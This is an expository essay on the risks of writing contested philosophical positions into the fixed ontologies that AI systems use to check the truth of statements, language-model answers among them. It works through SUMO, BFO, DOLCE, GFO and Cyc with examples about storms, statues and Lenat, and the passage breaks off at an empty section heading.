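# Risks of building contested philosophical commitments into AI systems' fixed ontologies

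## How an AI system checks truth against an ontology

In computer science, an ontology is a formal list of the kinds of things a system recognises, with axioms (statements the system takes as given) that relate those kinds to one another. Engineers write ontologies so that databases can share records and programs can draw conclusions from them. A program can also check whether a statement is true by comparing it with the ontology and the facts stored alongside it, then accepting the statement, rejecting it or leaving it open. Whoever writes the ontology has to decide what kinds of things there are, and philosophers still dispute some of those decisions. A statement can therefore fail the check solely because it conflicts with the writer's position on a disputed question.

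Truth-checking has a new purpose because language models, the programs behind chatbots, sometimes state falsehoods in fluent text. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025), in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, report on a workshop of more than 50 researchers. They argue that a program needs trusted knowledge to identify false information and must otherwise guess or rely on human experts. They want curated knowledge that people can inspect and verify, and an ontology is one form it could take.

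### Two senses of the word

In philosophy, ontology is the study of what exists. The philosopher Barry Smith, in *Ontology and Information Systems*, compares it to physics or chemistry. In his view, philosophers propose a list of categories as a hypothesis, and a discovery or a better argument may later overturn a claim they accept today.

Engineers borrowed the word "ontology" from philosophy to name something they build. *What is an ontology* (Guarino, Oberle and Staab, 2009) traces the engineering sense to an early definition of ontologies as "explicit specifications of conceptualizations", where a conceptualization is roughly the set of objects and relations that somebody assumes when describing a subject. Smith recounts that the builders of different databases used one label for different things, or different labels for one thing, and at first resolved the clashes case by case. A shared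 vocabulary with fixed definitions promised to let each group translate its terms only once.

Philosophers judge an ontology, or list of categories, by whether it is true, while engineers judge theirs by whether it serves the client. Smith complains that engineers therefore aim, at best, for truth relative to a conceptualization. That is probably good enough for an inventory of car parts. But once a program uses the inventory's categories to judge which statements are true, the inventory itself has to be true, and the engineer may never have tried to meet that standard.

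### What an ontology contains

A *class* is a kind of thing, such as Pizza or Storm. An *instance* is a particular thing that belongs to a class, such as the pizza on the table or last Tuesday's storm. Relations such as "has topping" link instances to each other. Axioms constrain how classes and relations can combine. The simplest axiom puts one class under another. For example, putting Rabbit under Mammal means that every rabbit is a mammal, and that whatever is true of all mammals is true of rabbits.

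A *disjointness* axiom states that two classes have no instance in common. Smith writes out an example from Cyc, a project begun in the 1980s to write down common sense for computers:

¬∃x (Set(x) ∧ Collection(x))

Under this axiom, nothing is both a set and a collection. Truth-checking relies heavily on such disjointness axioms. If an ontology had only axioms like "every rabbit is a mammal," no claim that a thing belongs to a class could contradict it, because everything could belong to every class without violating an axiom. A program can reject such a claim only if the ontology has some axiom that excludes something.

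The axioms and statements about particular instances together make up a *knowledge base*. Engineers call the axioms the T-box (for terminology) and the statements about instances the A-box (for assertions). For example, "Every employee is a person" goes in the T-box, and "Maria is an employee" goes in the A-box.

An ontology for one subject often extends an upper ontology, which supplies the most general categories. Beverley, Franda and colleagues, in *Ontologies, Arguments, and Large-Language Models*, discuss Basic Formal Ontology, an upper ontology that is also an international standard and includes general terms such as "object" and "process". People who extend it write each definition on the pattern "A is a B that Cs", so an agent is defined as a material entity capable of performing a planned act. These definitions link specific terms such as "electron" or "whale" to the most general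 ones, and each term inherits the axioms of those above it, including any that conflict with rival upper ontologies.

### The check, step by step

The program translates the sentence into a formula, φ, in the vocabulary of the ontology. It then adds φ to the knowledge base, K, and passes the result to a *reasoner*, software that works out what follows from a set of formulas.

The reasoner tests for consistency. A set of formulas is consistent if it has a *model* in the logician's sense, meaning a possible assignment of things to classes and relations that makes every formula true. Many reasoners search for a model directly. They start from the stated facts, add whatever the axioms require, and try each alternative where an axiom allows more than one. If every attempt puts some instance both in a class and outside it, no model exists. Ontology authors mostly write in description logics, which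 are logical languages with expressive power limited so that a reasoner can usually settle such questions efficiently.

A second test adds the denial of the sentence, ¬φ, to K instead. The two results together give the verdict:

- If K with φ has no model, K *contradicts* the sentence.
- If K with ¬φ has no model, K *entails* the sentence, since nothing could make K true and the sentence false.
- If both have models, the sentence is *undetermined*. K leaves room for it and for its denial.

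This method works only if K is consistent. If it is not, both tests fail for every sentence, and the program could "prove" or "refute" anything. Ontology developers therefore have to run the reasoner on their own axioms first.

A system that runs only the first test, for consistency with the knowledge base, will catch contradictions but let through every falsehood that the knowledge base doesn't rule out.

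### Open and closed worlds

Most facts are missing from any knowledge base, so "undetermined" should be a common verdict, but designers choose how the program handles these cases. Under the *open-world assumption*, which description logics make, the program returns "undetermined" when the knowledge base entails neither a statement nor its negation. Under the *closed-world assumption*, the program treats a simple positive statement as false unless the knowledge base entails it, so these statements are never undetermined.

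Treating any statement missing from the records as false is sensible for a payroll. If the list of employees is complete and Maria is not on it, she is not an employee. Smith's counterexample is a patient record that does not mention diabetes. A closed-world program would answer "no" if asked whether the patient has diabetes, though perhaps no doctor ever tested for it.

The closed-world assumption can make a consistent knowledge base contradictory. Suppose a record states that a patient has type 1 or type 2 diabetes, but not which. The knowledge base entails neither alternative, so the program adds the denial of each, and together the denials contradict the record. Engineers can avoid some of this trouble by applying the assumption only to the parts they know to be complete, such as the payroll.

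Closed-world programs have a further problem with contested questions, because they treat omitted statements as false. If nobody entered a statement on whether crabs feel pain, the program marks "crabs feel pain" false, even if the people who wrote it had no view on crabs or never thought about them.

### A storm that is not an object

The following case is an invented one, small enough to work through in full. An ontology has three axioms and its knowledge base has one stored fact:

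1. Nothing is both an object and a process: ¬∃x (Object(x) ∧ Process(x))
2. Every storm is a process: ∀x (Storm(x) → Process(x))
3. Every physical object is an object: ∀x (PhysicalObject(x) → Object(x))
4. The thing labelled *s* is a storm: Storm(s)

Suppose someone submits the sentence "the storm is a physical object that moved north". The program translates it as PhysicalObject(s) ∧ MovedNorth(s) and adds it to the four lines above. Lines 2 and 4 imply that *s* is a process, while line 3 and the new sentence imply that *s* is an object. Line 1 rules out being both, so no model exists and the program rejects the sentence.

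The storm may well have moved north, and radar may have tracked it the whole way. Adding the radar track to the knowledge base would not resolve the contradiction, because the contradiction does not involve the claim that the storm moved.

A more careful translator would split the sentence in two. The program would then mark "the storm moved north" as undetermined, or as entailed if the storm's track is on file, and reject only "the storm is a physical object." But whether this works depends on the other axioms. Ontologies commonly restrict which classes a relation can apply to, and an author might reasonably write that only objects move. The program would then also reject "the storm moved north," an ordinary weather report, because it contradicts that axiom.

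The logic does not single out the culprit either. Lines 1 to 4 and the submitted sentence cannot all be true, and dropping any one of the five would restore consistency. The program blames the sentence only because its designers decided that the knowledge base takes precedence. Different axioms give different verdicts on the same storm:

| Axioms about storms | "The storm is a physical object", open world | Same sentence, closed world |
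|---|---|---|
| Storms are processes; no process is an object | Contradicted | False |
| Storms are processes; a process may also be an object | Undetermined | False |
| Storms are physical objects; no process is an object | Entailed | True |

A philosopher who thinks that objects stretch through time as processes do would reject line 1 and land in the second row.

Terminologies in practical use classify the same thing differently. Smith looked up blood in several of them around 2002. GALEN, a medical ontology, put it under soft tissue. SNOMED, a nomenclature that pathologists maintain, put it under body fluid, a kind of liquid substance. WordNet, a dictionary-like database of English, listed it as one of the four bodily humours. These differences do no harm until somebody adds a disjointness axiom. If an ontology kept SNOMED's classification and declared that no liquid is a tissue, a program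 using it would reject "blood is a tissue", which histology textbooks routinely state.

### Checking the answers of language models

*Improving the Accuracy of Black-Box Language Models with Ontologies* (Monti, Kutz and colleagues, 2024) proposes running this check on a language model's answers in a loop. The proposal starts from the AI researcher Yann LeCun's argument that errors accumulate because a language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If each token has probability p of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. If p is 1%, a 100-token answer is correct about 37% of the time. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that a model never recovers from one, so it is more useful as a reason to check answers than as a forecast of their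 accuracy.

The loop treats the language model as a closed box and does not retrain it. The program prompts the model for a short answer in simple terms that have counterparts in the ontology. A module that Monti and colleagues call the "formulizer" turns the answer into a formula, and a reasoner checks whether the formula is consistent with the knowledge base. If it isn't, the program extracts a minimal inconsistent set, which is an inconsistent set of formulas that would become consistent if any one were removed. Another module translates the negation of that set into English, and the program sends it to the model as an objection beginning with "But". The program may also suggest a repair, such as a weaker version of the model's claim. The model then answers again.

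In the storm example, the minimal inconsistent set would contain line 1, which bans anything from being both an object and a process, and the model's own sentence. Under the proposal, the program can output a message that the model must accept some facts and give up others, so the model revises its answer while the ontology stays the same. If the model complied, it would state the ontology authors' position on objects and processes as if it were a correction about storms.

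Monti and colleagues offer a roadmap but no results, and they write that the design still needs concrete examples. They say that putting it into practice would require, among other things, a separate ontology for every subject a prompt might raise. They also worry that a model has to follow logic fairly well to benefit from an objection, and that the models of 2024 handled negation especially badly. Of all their caveats, this worry about models' abilities is the most likely to be out of date. The core test checks only whether an answer is consistent with the ontology, though they would supplement it with scores for coherence, so a false answer that contradicts nothing in the ontology could pass.

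Measurements have to come from a looser design. In *Beyond Statistical Parroting*, a student project presented at a workshop in November 2025, Babaei Giglou, Burbach and colleagues put the ontology into the model's prompt, and no reasoner checks the answer afterwards. They describe the ontology as "the primary source of truth" and allow that the model's own knowledge may be incomplete or wrong.

One study used the Pizza Ontology, a teaching example with 100 classes and 800 axioms. The researchers wrote 60 questions about it, discarded nine as flawed, and put the remaining 51 to six models from the Qwen and Llama families, ranging from half a billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Two people separately answered each question. GPT-4o, another language model, compared their answers, found agreement on 76% of questions, and merged each pair into one reference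 answer. Another program then scored each model by how close in meaning its answers were to the reference answers.

When the models were given only the question, their average scores ranged from about 40 to 46 out of 100. Telling them to stick to pizza added at most 1.3 points. Adding the ontology in the file format that suited them best raised the largest Qwen model from 45.7 to 60.3 and the largest Llama from 46.4 to 55.2. With the same content in another format, the Llama model scored 39.7, lower than it did without the ontology. The smallest Qwen model did worse with the ontology in every format. On questions that combined several conditions, the large Llama dropped from 46.2 to 36.0, and Babaei Giglou and colleagues suggest that complex axioms may confuse a model. They note that language models have no built-in way to work out everything a set of axioms implies, and they recommend combining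 them with automated reasoners.

The gains for the larger models look real, but similarity to a reference answer is only a rough measure of accuracy, and the reference answers come from the ontology. One question was which pizzas have a thin and crispy base, and the reference answer includes the Napoletana, even though pizza from Naples is known for being soft. A model that left it out for that reason would have scored lower despite being right.

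Babaei Giglou and colleagues concede that a language model may contain more knowledge than a simple teaching ontology. They expect this problem to fade with specialised ontologies, which should be more complete and authoritative. That seems plausible for facts within the speciality. But a biochemist's authority on enzymes does not cover whether anything can be both an object and a process, and a biochemical ontology that extends an upper ontology may well contain axioms on that question as well as on enzymes.

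Two other designs come closer to the full check. In 2025, Vsevolodovna and Monti proposed a pipeline in which reasoners look for inconsistencies in a model's statements and feed them back for correction. In 2024, Allemang and Sequeda used an ontology's constraints to validate and repair database queries written by a language model, and reported significant gains in accuracy on company databases. The second design uses the ontology to check the query but takes the answer from the database, so the answer depends much less on whether the ontology's categories are right.

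### Agreement with the axioms, and truth

All of these checks measure whether a statement agrees with a set of axioms. Agreement amounts to truth only if the axioms and stored facts are true and the formula means what the original sentence meant. When both conditions hold, logic guarantees that an entailed sentence is true and a contradicted one is false. If either condition fails, that guarantee is lost, but the system's verdict looks the same.

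A translator can make ordinary mistakes, such as missing that a word has two meanings. Chaudhri and colleagues give the examples "the bottle contains wine" and "the wine contains alcohol", where "contains" first means holding something inside and then having it as an ingredient. If a translator used one relation for both, and in the ontology only vessels could contain things and no vessel was a liquid, the program would reject the second sentence. Anyone who compared the sentence with the formula could see the mistake and fix it.

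When an AI system rejects the sentence "A storm is a physical object", the cause may be a poor translation into the ontology's formal language. The speaker perhaps means only that a storm consists of air and water and has a location, and a formula that used a weaker class than "physical object" would pass the check. But another speaker may mean exactly what the formula means. Retranslating the sentence will not help in that case, because the speaker disagrees with the ontology's axiom.

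In some systems, an axiom like the one about objects and processes could not be false. Smith discusses online trading, where a deal counts as a deal only if it takes place inside the system, so the record and the fact coincide. He finds this idea much less tempting for a bank's clients, who are people whether or not a database lists them. Storms also exist independently of any database, so an axiom about them could be false. More weather data would not reveal the mistake, however, because the program accepts only observations that are consistent with the axiom.

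## Philosophical positions inside upper ontologies

The axiom that made the program reject the storm sentence, that nothing is both an object and a process, also appears in the Suggested Upper Merged Ontology (SUMO), a working upper ontology. SUMO divides physical things into two disjoint classes, Object and Process. *Towards a Standard Upper Ontology*, Niles and Pease's account of how they built SUMO at the company Teknowledge, reports "much heated debate" over that axiom on the project's mailing list. Philosophers have argued about the same point for decades, but the engineers chose a position so they could finish the ontology.

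### Ontological commitment

The philosopher W. V. Quine gave the standard test for what must exist if a theory is true in his 1948 essay "On What There Is". He summarized it as "To be is to be the value of a variable". To apply the test, one rewrites the theory in logical notation, using variables and the phrase "there is an x such that". The theory is committed to the existence of whatever those variables must range over for its statements to be true.

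For example, "Some dogs are white" becomes ∃x (Dog(x) ∧ White(x)). For this to be true, the things x can stand for must include a white dog, but doghood and whiteness need not exist. In "Some zoological species are cross-fertile", however, the variables range over species, which are abstract, so anyone who asserts the sentence is committed to the existence of species until they find a paraphrase that mentions only animals.

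Quine held that his test shows only what a theory says there is, which may differ from what there is. He described it as a way to check whether a statement conforms to an ontology that somebody already holds, which is close to what the reasoner does in a truth-check. He treated choosing between rival ontologies as a separate matter, and thought people should do it much as scientists choose between theories.

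His test also covers only claims about existence. A disjointness axiom rules something out without claiming that anything exists, so "commitment" needs a slightly wider sense. An ontology's commitments are whatever must exist or be the case for its statements to be true. A commitment is *contested* when informed people reject it for reasons nobody has answered to general satisfaction.

Opinion surveys give some idea of how contested a position is. In *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023), David Bourget and David Chalmers report the results of a 2020 survey answered by 1,785 academic philosophers. About 42% accepted or leaned towards nominalism, which denies that abstract objects such as numbers exist, and about 38% towards Platonism, which holds that they do. The survey can't settle whether numbers exist, but it does show that an engineer who writes either answer into an axiom can't appeal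 to a consensus of experts.

### Four ontologies and their subject matter

Four upper ontologies make a useful comparison: SUMO; Basic Formal Ontology (BFO), developed by Barry Smith and his associates; DOLCE, from the Laboratory for Applied Ontology in Italy; and the General Formal Ontology (GFO). The main source for comparing them is the Construction Innovation Hub's *A survey of Top-Level Ontologies*, which covers 37 candidates for a British project to connect data about buildings and infrastructure. The survey found that only a few candidates stated their commitments openly. It lists a choice as "not assessed" where it could not be determined from the documentation, and SUMO has many of those entries.

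It helps to know what each upper ontology is meant to describe before comparing their philosophical positions. Semy, Pulvermacher and Obrst (2004), in *Toward the Use of an Upper Ontology*, distinguish descriptive ontologies, which try to capture how people think and talk, from revisionary ones, which try to capture the world as science and philosophy find it. A descriptive ontology might reasonably class a tomato as a vegetable, as English speakers do, even though botanists class it as a fruit. Borgo, Ferrario and colleagues (2023), in *DOLCE*, call their ontology descriptive and aim to model a commonsense view of reality. The Construction Innovation Hub classes SUMO as descriptive too, but counts BFO and GFO as attempts to describe what really exists.

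If a sentence contradicts DOLCE's axioms, that is primarily evidence that it departs from common sense. If a program labels the sentence "false" on that basis, the label is a stronger claim than DOLCE's builders made.

### Persistence

A table persists if it exists at more than one time. Endurantists hold that the whole table is present at each moment of its existence and that it has no temporal parts. Perdurantists hold that the table is spread out in time as well as in space. On their view, the table as it exists today is one of its temporal parts, just as a leg is one of its spatial parts.

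The distinction between enduring and perduring objects is harder to write as an axiom than it sounds. Toyoshima, in *Foundations for Ontology of Persistence*, finds four different tests in the literature, and the builders of upper ontologies don't all use the same ones. The tests concern whether objects have temporal parts, whether one thing is part of another only at a time or timelessly, whether an object has its properties only relative to a time, and what region of space-time it fills. Toyoshima favours the last, in a version by the philosopher Maureen Donnelly. In this version, an enduring table exactly fills many three-dimensional regions, one for each moment, while a perduring table exactly fills a single four-dimensional region that covers its entire history.

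The main argument for perdurantism concerns change. David Lewis made it in 1986 with the example of a person who is bent while sitting and straight while standing. Nothing can be both bent and straight. If people have temporal parts, one part is bent and another is straight, so there is no contradiction, just as a road can be wide in one town and narrow in the next. Endurantists answer that the person is bent *at* one time and straight *at* another. Lewis objected that this makes shape a relation to times, whereas it seems to be something a body simply has.

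Judith Jarvis Thomson argued against temporal parts in 1983, saying they have an absurd consequence. If perdurantists are right, someone who has held a piece of chalk for an hour now has something in their hand that is white, dusty and made of chalk, and no part of it was there three minutes ago. On this view, new chalk keeps coming into existence out of nothing. Thomson thought this obviously false, though a perdurantist can reply that a new part of an old piece of chalk is unsurprising.

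BFO, DOLCE and SUMO all have endurantist axioms for ordinary objects. In BFO, continuants, the category that includes people and tables, "have no temporal parts", and only processes do. Niles and Pease had a practical reason for taking the endurantist position in SUMO. They wanted to reuse existing work on processes and on the parts of objects, and some of that work assumed a substantive notion of object.

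GFO is harder to classify. Toyoshima quotes its builders as saying that the mind creates continuants and their persistence. On their account, what exists outside the mind is a process, and the cat at noon is a momentary boundary of that process. He concludes that GFO either has a perdurantist account or has no persisting objects at all. The Construction Innovation Hub, however, lists GFO with BFO and DOLCE in its survey because it asked whether an ontology separates objects from events, and GFO has categories for both. Someone who chose GFO from the survey's table could wrongly expect it to agree with BFO about how people persist.

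### A statue and its clay

A sculptor buys a lump of clay on Monday and makes a statue from it on Tuesday. Are the statue and the lump one object or two?

The lump existed on Monday, before the statue did. If the sculptor squashes the statue on Wednesday, only the lump will survive. If the lump and the statue were one thing, whatever is true of one would be true of the other, so they must be two things. Against this, the scales show the weight of one lump. The supposed two things consist of the same atoms in the same arrangement, and it is hard to see what could make one of them older or better able to survive squashing than the other.

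The Construction Innovation Hub points out another problem with the two-things view. In the version it describes, the statue and the clay share a location but no parts. The statue has an arm, the clay has an arm-shaped part in the same place, and if one breaks off, the other must too. An ontology that follows this view needs axioms to coordinate the two sets of parts.

Perdurantists can avoid the duplication by treating the statue as a temporal part of the lump, the part from Tuesday to Wednesday. The two then overlap as a street can overlap with a longer bus route. But in 1975 Allan Gibbard described a case that this answer does not settle, in which the statue and the lump come into existence together and are destroyed together, so they share all their temporal parts. The lump still *could* have survived squashing, and the statue could not. Anyone who accepts that difference as real is back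 to two things, so treating them as one requires explaining it away.

The Hub's table lists BFO and DOLCE as allowing distinct things to share a place, but its example for BFO is a person standing in a doorway, a material thing inside an immaterial one, which doesn't settle the statue case. A table in *Toward a systematic conflict resolution framework for ontologies* lists "stuff", such as clay, as something DOLCE admits and BFO doesn't, so BFO at least has no separate category for the lump. The Hub's table gives no answer for GFO.

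SUMO is "not assessed", but its published axioms come close to implying that a statue is not identical to its clay. Niles and Pease define a ContinuousObject as something whose parts are all of the same kind as the whole, and give clay as an example. A CorpuscularObject is anything that is not a ContinuousObject. The arm of a statue is not a statue, so someone extending SUMO would naturally put statues under CorpuscularObject. A reasoner would then reject "the statue is the clay", because one thing would have to belong to both a class and its complement. Niles and Pease don't discuss statues, and they may not have intended to take a position.

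### Universals

A realist about universals says that two red roses share one thing, redness, which explains why they are alike and why a single word fits them both. A nominalist says that there are only the roses and the words or concepts people apply to them. Quine sided with the nominalist in his 1948 essay "On What There Is". He argued that houses, roses and sunsets can all be red, and that adding an entity called redness explains nothing further. The realist's best reply uses Quine's own test, which says that a theory is committed to whatever must exist for it to be true. Biologists talk about species and physicists about numbers, and nobody has found a way to paraphrase everything they say without referring to such things.

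*Foundational Choices in DOLCE* (2020) sets out three ways engineers might represent the color of two red roses, *a* and *b*. With universals, both roses are instances of one property F. With *tropes*, which are properties that belong to only one thing, each rose has its own redness, and the two rednesses are exactly alike. In the middle position, each rose has its own redness, and each redness is an instance of F.

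The Construction Innovation Hub did not assess whether each ontology treats universals as real, so this comparison uses other sources. The BFO specification uses the phrase "graph of universals" and requires every universal to have instances. BFO has no category for concepts. DOLCE's top category is Particular, and its builders think of the categories below it as products of human perception and convention. Galton's *The Treatment of Time in Upper Ontologies* explains that in DOLCE a flower has a colour of its own, and the shade is a region in an abstract space of colours. Apart from the abstract space, this is close to the trope view.

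SUMO's builders took a third course, making Female an instance of BiologicalAttribute, a kind of Attribute, which falls under Abstract, instead of dividing animals into male and female classes. Variables in SUMO can therefore range over femaleness, so by Quine's test SUMO is committed to an abstract thing outside space and time, though Niles and Pease only wanted a tidy way to classify animals. GFO has both universals and particulars, and its categories can be instances of further categories, through any number of levels.

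Upper ontologies differ in whether they include numbers, which can affect the result when a program checks a statement such as "there is a prime number between 10 and 12". In DOLCE and SUMO, numbers can go under the abstract branch. BFO currently excludes numbers, and Galton notes that it doesn't appear to have a category of abstract entities. BFO's builders left room for additions, so an open-world program that used it would return "undetermined" for the statement. A closed-world program would mark the statement false, even though it is true.

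### Things that never happened

A surgeon books an operation for Tuesday, but the patient recovers first and the hospital cancels it. The obvious way to record this is ∃x (Operation(x) ∧ Cancelled(x)). By Quine's test, that is true only if there exists an operation that never took place.

Quine ridiculed the idea of merely possible things. He asked whether the possible fat man in a doorway and the possible bald man in that doorway are the same possible man or two, and how many possible men are in the doorway. No one could say how to find out, so he concluded that talk of such things makes no real sense.

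Engineers have reasons to put up with possible worlds, or complete ways things might have gone, in an ontology. The Construction Innovation Hub points out that most information systems need to represent cancelled meetings and buildings that are never built. If an ontology includes possible worlds, a cancelled meeting takes place in one of them, and the same rules apply to it as to any other meeting. Possible worlds also separate kinds that happen to have the same members. Suppose every animal with a heart also has a kidney. The two descriptions then pick out the same animals in the actual world, and only a possible animal with a heart and no kidney can show that they mean different things.

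Nine of the ten ontologies for which the Hub records a choice use possible worlds, including DOLCE and GFO, and BFO does not. SUMO is again "not assessed". BFO's developers say they use dispositions, such as the fragility of a glass, to describe what might happen without referring to possible worlds or possible objects. The glass and its fragility both exist now, even if the glass never breaks.

Dispositions don't obviously help with the hospital's cancelled operation. A careful user of BFO would describe the booking, which actually exists, as the thing that was cancelled. A program that translated the sentence more literally would represent the operation itself as the thing cancelled. If the ontology also had the axioms that every operation takes place at some time and that nothing cancelled ever takes place, the program would reject the true sentence "Tuesday's operation was cancelled"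 as a contradiction.

Unicorns cause a different problem, because every universal in BFO has instances and so there can be no universal *unicorn*. An author could still define a class with no members, but in standard logic any statement about all the members of an empty class is true, including both "every unicorn has one horn" and "every unicorn has three horns".

Nine of ten ontologies use possible worlds, but this is weak evidence about what exists, because the Hub explains the choice by its convenience. Every ontology that makes an explicit choice about time adopts eternalism, the view that past and future things are as real as present ones, and the Hub gives a similar reason for this. A database would do much more work if it had to revise its records every time something moved from the future into the past. That does not refute presentism, the view that only the present exists.

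The choices also tend to come as a set. The Hub checked ontologies for five distinctions: space from time, objects from their locations, things from their properties, objects from events, and material from immaterial things. BFO, DOLCE and GFO make all five, while BORO, an ontology for business systems, makes none. Someone who adopts BFO for its treatment of diseases, for example, also adopts its position on chalk and statues.

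### Lenat during 1990

Douglas Lenat founded Cyc and led it for decades. Is the following sentence true?

"Lenat during 1990 is a part of Lenat."

In Cyc's 1990 design, people and tables are chunks of space-time with temporal pieces. Lenat is a long chunk that begins with his birth, and "Lenat during 1990" names the piece of it between 1 January and 31 December of that year. Since a piece of a chunk is part of it, "Lenat during 1990" is part of Lenat.

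The check against BFO needs two axioms, given here in simplified form, and one stored fact:

1. Every person is a continuant: ∀x (Person(x) → Continuant(x))
2. No continuant has a temporal part: ¬∃x ∃y (Continuant(x) ∧ TemporalPart(y, x))
3. Lenat is a person: Person(lenat)

The sentence becomes TemporalPart(lenat1990, lenat). Lines 1 and 3 imply that Lenat is a continuant, and by line 2 no continuant has a temporal part, so the reasoner reports a contradiction.

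A translator could read the sentence in other ways. Grenon and Smith argue in *SNAP and SPAN* that describing a changing world takes two inventories, one of the things that exist at an instant and one of processes spread over time. BFO includes both, with Lenat in the first and his life in the second. If "Lenat during 1990" means a year of his life, and the second "Lenat" means his whole life, the sentence is true in BFO too, because that year is part of his life. But this differs from the claim that Cyc's design makes true, which is that the person himself, who has a weight and a desk, has a year-long piece as a part.

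No observation could decide between the two verdicts, because any measurement that fits one description fits the other. Both ontologies can represent every photograph of Lenat, every medical record and the position of each of his atoms at each moment of 1990. If he weighed 80 kg that June, then in Cyc's terms his June piece weighed 80 kg, and in BFO's terms he weighed 80 kg relative to June.

Physics may bear on the dispute indirectly. According to special relativity, observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events are simultaneous. Some philosophers argue that this favours perdurantism, because endurantists describe an object as wholly present at a single moment. Galton notes that BFO's developers acknowledge the problem of reference frames for both space and time but do little more with it. However, endurantists have restated their view to suit relativity, and both sides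 accept the same experimental results.

The Construction Innovation Hub classifies Cyc as having intentionally few commitments and reports that its developers thought the topmost levels didn't matter much. That was probably a sensible view of where the hard work lay. But the 1990 design implies a definite answer to the question about Lenat, and a program that used the design to check statements would give that answer whether or not the developers cared about it.

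### Are the two verdicts in conflict?

Cyc's builders and BFO's may merely use the word "part" differently, in which case nobody is wrong. Rudolf Carnap defended a view of this kind in "Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology" (1950). He argued that adopting a way of talking about things, numbers or space-time regions means adopting a "linguistic framework" with rules for answering questions. Within the framework of everyday things, we can answer "Is there a white piece of paper on my desk?" by looking at the desk. But Carnap held that no evidence or proof could settle whether there *really* are things, apart from any framework, and that the only sensible question left is whether the framework is useful.

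Carnap's account fits the history of SUMO very well. Niles and Pease chose endurantism so that they could reuse other people's work, which on Carnap's view is the right sort of reason. They did not claim to have found that objects lack temporal parts.

Eli Hirsch gave a more precise version in a 2005 paper on physical objects and verbal disputes. He counts a dispute as verbal if each side ought to agree that a community that talked the way the other side does would be saying true things in its own language. The dispute over persistence easily meets this condition. A BFO author who learned that Cyc's "Lenat during 1990" corresponds to a certain stretch of Lenat's life could work out when any Cyc sentence about it was true, and would have no reason to call those sentences false. Hirsch adds that English generally matches common sense, so a philosopher who makes startling claims about tables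 in plain English is probably mistaken about English.

If Carnap or Hirsch is right, neither BFO nor Cyc's design needs to change. But a program that prints "false" beside the Lenat sentence is making an error, because it presents a choice of language as a discovery about Lenat. It could instead print that the sentence conflicts with BFO's rule for the word "part", or translate the sentence into the claim about his life and accept it.

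Theodore Sider disagrees with this reply. In *Writing the Book of the World* (2011), he argues that the world has a structure of its own and that one language can match it better than another, even when each translates into the other. A chemist could use a word that means "green until 2030 and blue afterwards" and translate every result into ordinary terms, but the language would still describe the world badly. If Sider is right about objects as well as colours, one of the two accounts of Lenat is better than the other, regardless of convenience. This would not support the program's verdict, because either BFO's axiom or Cyc's could be the one that misdescribes the world, and no one has shown which.

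Hirsch seems to have the stronger case on persistence, because the translations are easy to find. His case is weaker for the later items on the list. A nominalist has no obvious translation for "there are infinitely many primes", and Hirsch himself mostly confines his claim to disputes about physical objects. Hardly anyone would say that people who disagree about whether crabs feel pain have merely chosen different languages. If a program marks "crabs feel pain" false because of an axiom about which animals have minds, rewording the report won't correct the mistake.

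## Whether one upper ontology can serve every subject

The builders of SUMO, BFO, DOLCE and GFO took different positions on statues, universals and things that never happened, so a program may accept or reject the same sentence depending on which ontology it uses. This would matter less if one of these ontologies were correct for every subject. Some ontologists have argued that a single upper ontology is possible and badly needed, and BFO's developers offer theirs for use in all the sciences.

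### The argument for a single ontology

Supporters of a single upper ontology start from a practical need to combine data from different sources, which is possible only if the data share categories. They then argue that since all the sciences describe one reality, everyone should share one set of most general categories.

Hardly anyone disputes the practical need. Jansen and Smith (2025) write in *Categories in Top-Level Ontologies* that applied ontology arose with computers, to help people find and combine data from companies, governments and other organisations. ISO (2021), the international standards body, gives much the same purpose for what it calls a top-level ontology.

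One argument for shared categories is that they reduce the number of translations needed. If n groups each have their own ontology, translating directly between every pair takes n(n − 1)/2 translations, whereas linking each group's terms to one upper ontology takes only n links. Jansen and Smith count more than 600 ontologies that define their terms under BFO. Translating directly between every pair of 600 ontologies would take 179,700 translations.

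That saving is large, but it doesn't depend on the upper ontology being true. Traders save the same kind of work by quoting every price in dollars, which only requires that they all use the same currency. A few upper ontologies would also save almost as much work as one, provided that translations between them lose little. If the 600 groups used four between them, and someone translated between each pair of those four, the total would be 606 translations, only six more than with a single upper ontology.

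Jansen and Smith also argue for top categories from the way BFO defines terms. Its definitions have the form "A is a B that Cs", so each term relies on a more general one, which needs its own definition. This chain has to stop at terms too general to define. That is a good reason for every system of definitions to have top categories, but medicine and banking could still have different ones.

So the case for a single upper ontology depends mostly on the claim about reality. Jansen and Smith take categories to be the highest kinds of beings, not kinds of words or concepts. They think BFO's basic structure represents reality more adequately than the scheme that inspired it, in Aristotle's *Categories*. But one reality can have several accurate descriptions. A geological map and a bus map of the same city share almost no categories, and both can be right because neither contradicts the other.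 Upper ontologies could coexist in the same way if their axioms never conflicted.

### Realism as a working method

Barry Smith and Werner Ceusters defended the claim about reality in a 2010 paper on ontological realism. They recommended that scientists treat the general terms in their ontologies as referring to universals, kinds that exist in the world whatever anyone thinks about them. On their view, if two research groups have conflicting ontologies of cells, at least one group has made a mistake, and they can examine cells to find out which. If each group were describing only its own concepts, both could be right and neither would have a reason to change. Smith and Ceusters expected ontologies based on this principle to improve together as the science did, and they pointed to the OBO Foundry, a family of biomedical ontologies whose developers were already following it.

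They were replying to Gary Merrill, who had argued earlier that year that their realism was a distraction. Merrill accepted many of their criticisms of older medical terminologies, but he didn't think the criticisms depended on a theory of universals. For example, if a terminology lists "diabetes of unknown type" as a third type beside type 1 and type 2, a realist will object that no such universal exists. A nominalist can object just as well that every patient given that label has some definite type of diabetes, whether or not anyone has tested for it.

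Smith and Ceusters answered that Merrill had found no errors in their work and had attacked views about universals that they didn't hold. Merrill published a rejoinder the same year. *Foundational ontologies in action*, the introduction to a 2022 special issue of *Applied Ontology*, still describes the debate as "alive and kicking".

Merrill seems to be right about universals. When two ontologies of cells conflict, the useful rule is to investigate cells. That rule requires cells to exist independently of the people describing them, but it doesn't require a further entity that all cells share. Smith and Ceusters are more convincing when they insist that an ontology can be wrong about the world, since otherwise nobody would have a reason to correct it.

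However, their method also needs something to investigate. Two teams who disagree about cell division can use a microscope, but no instrument can settle whether a statue is identical to its clay. Telling the teams that only one of them can be right doesn't help them find out which.

### SUMO and the ISO standards

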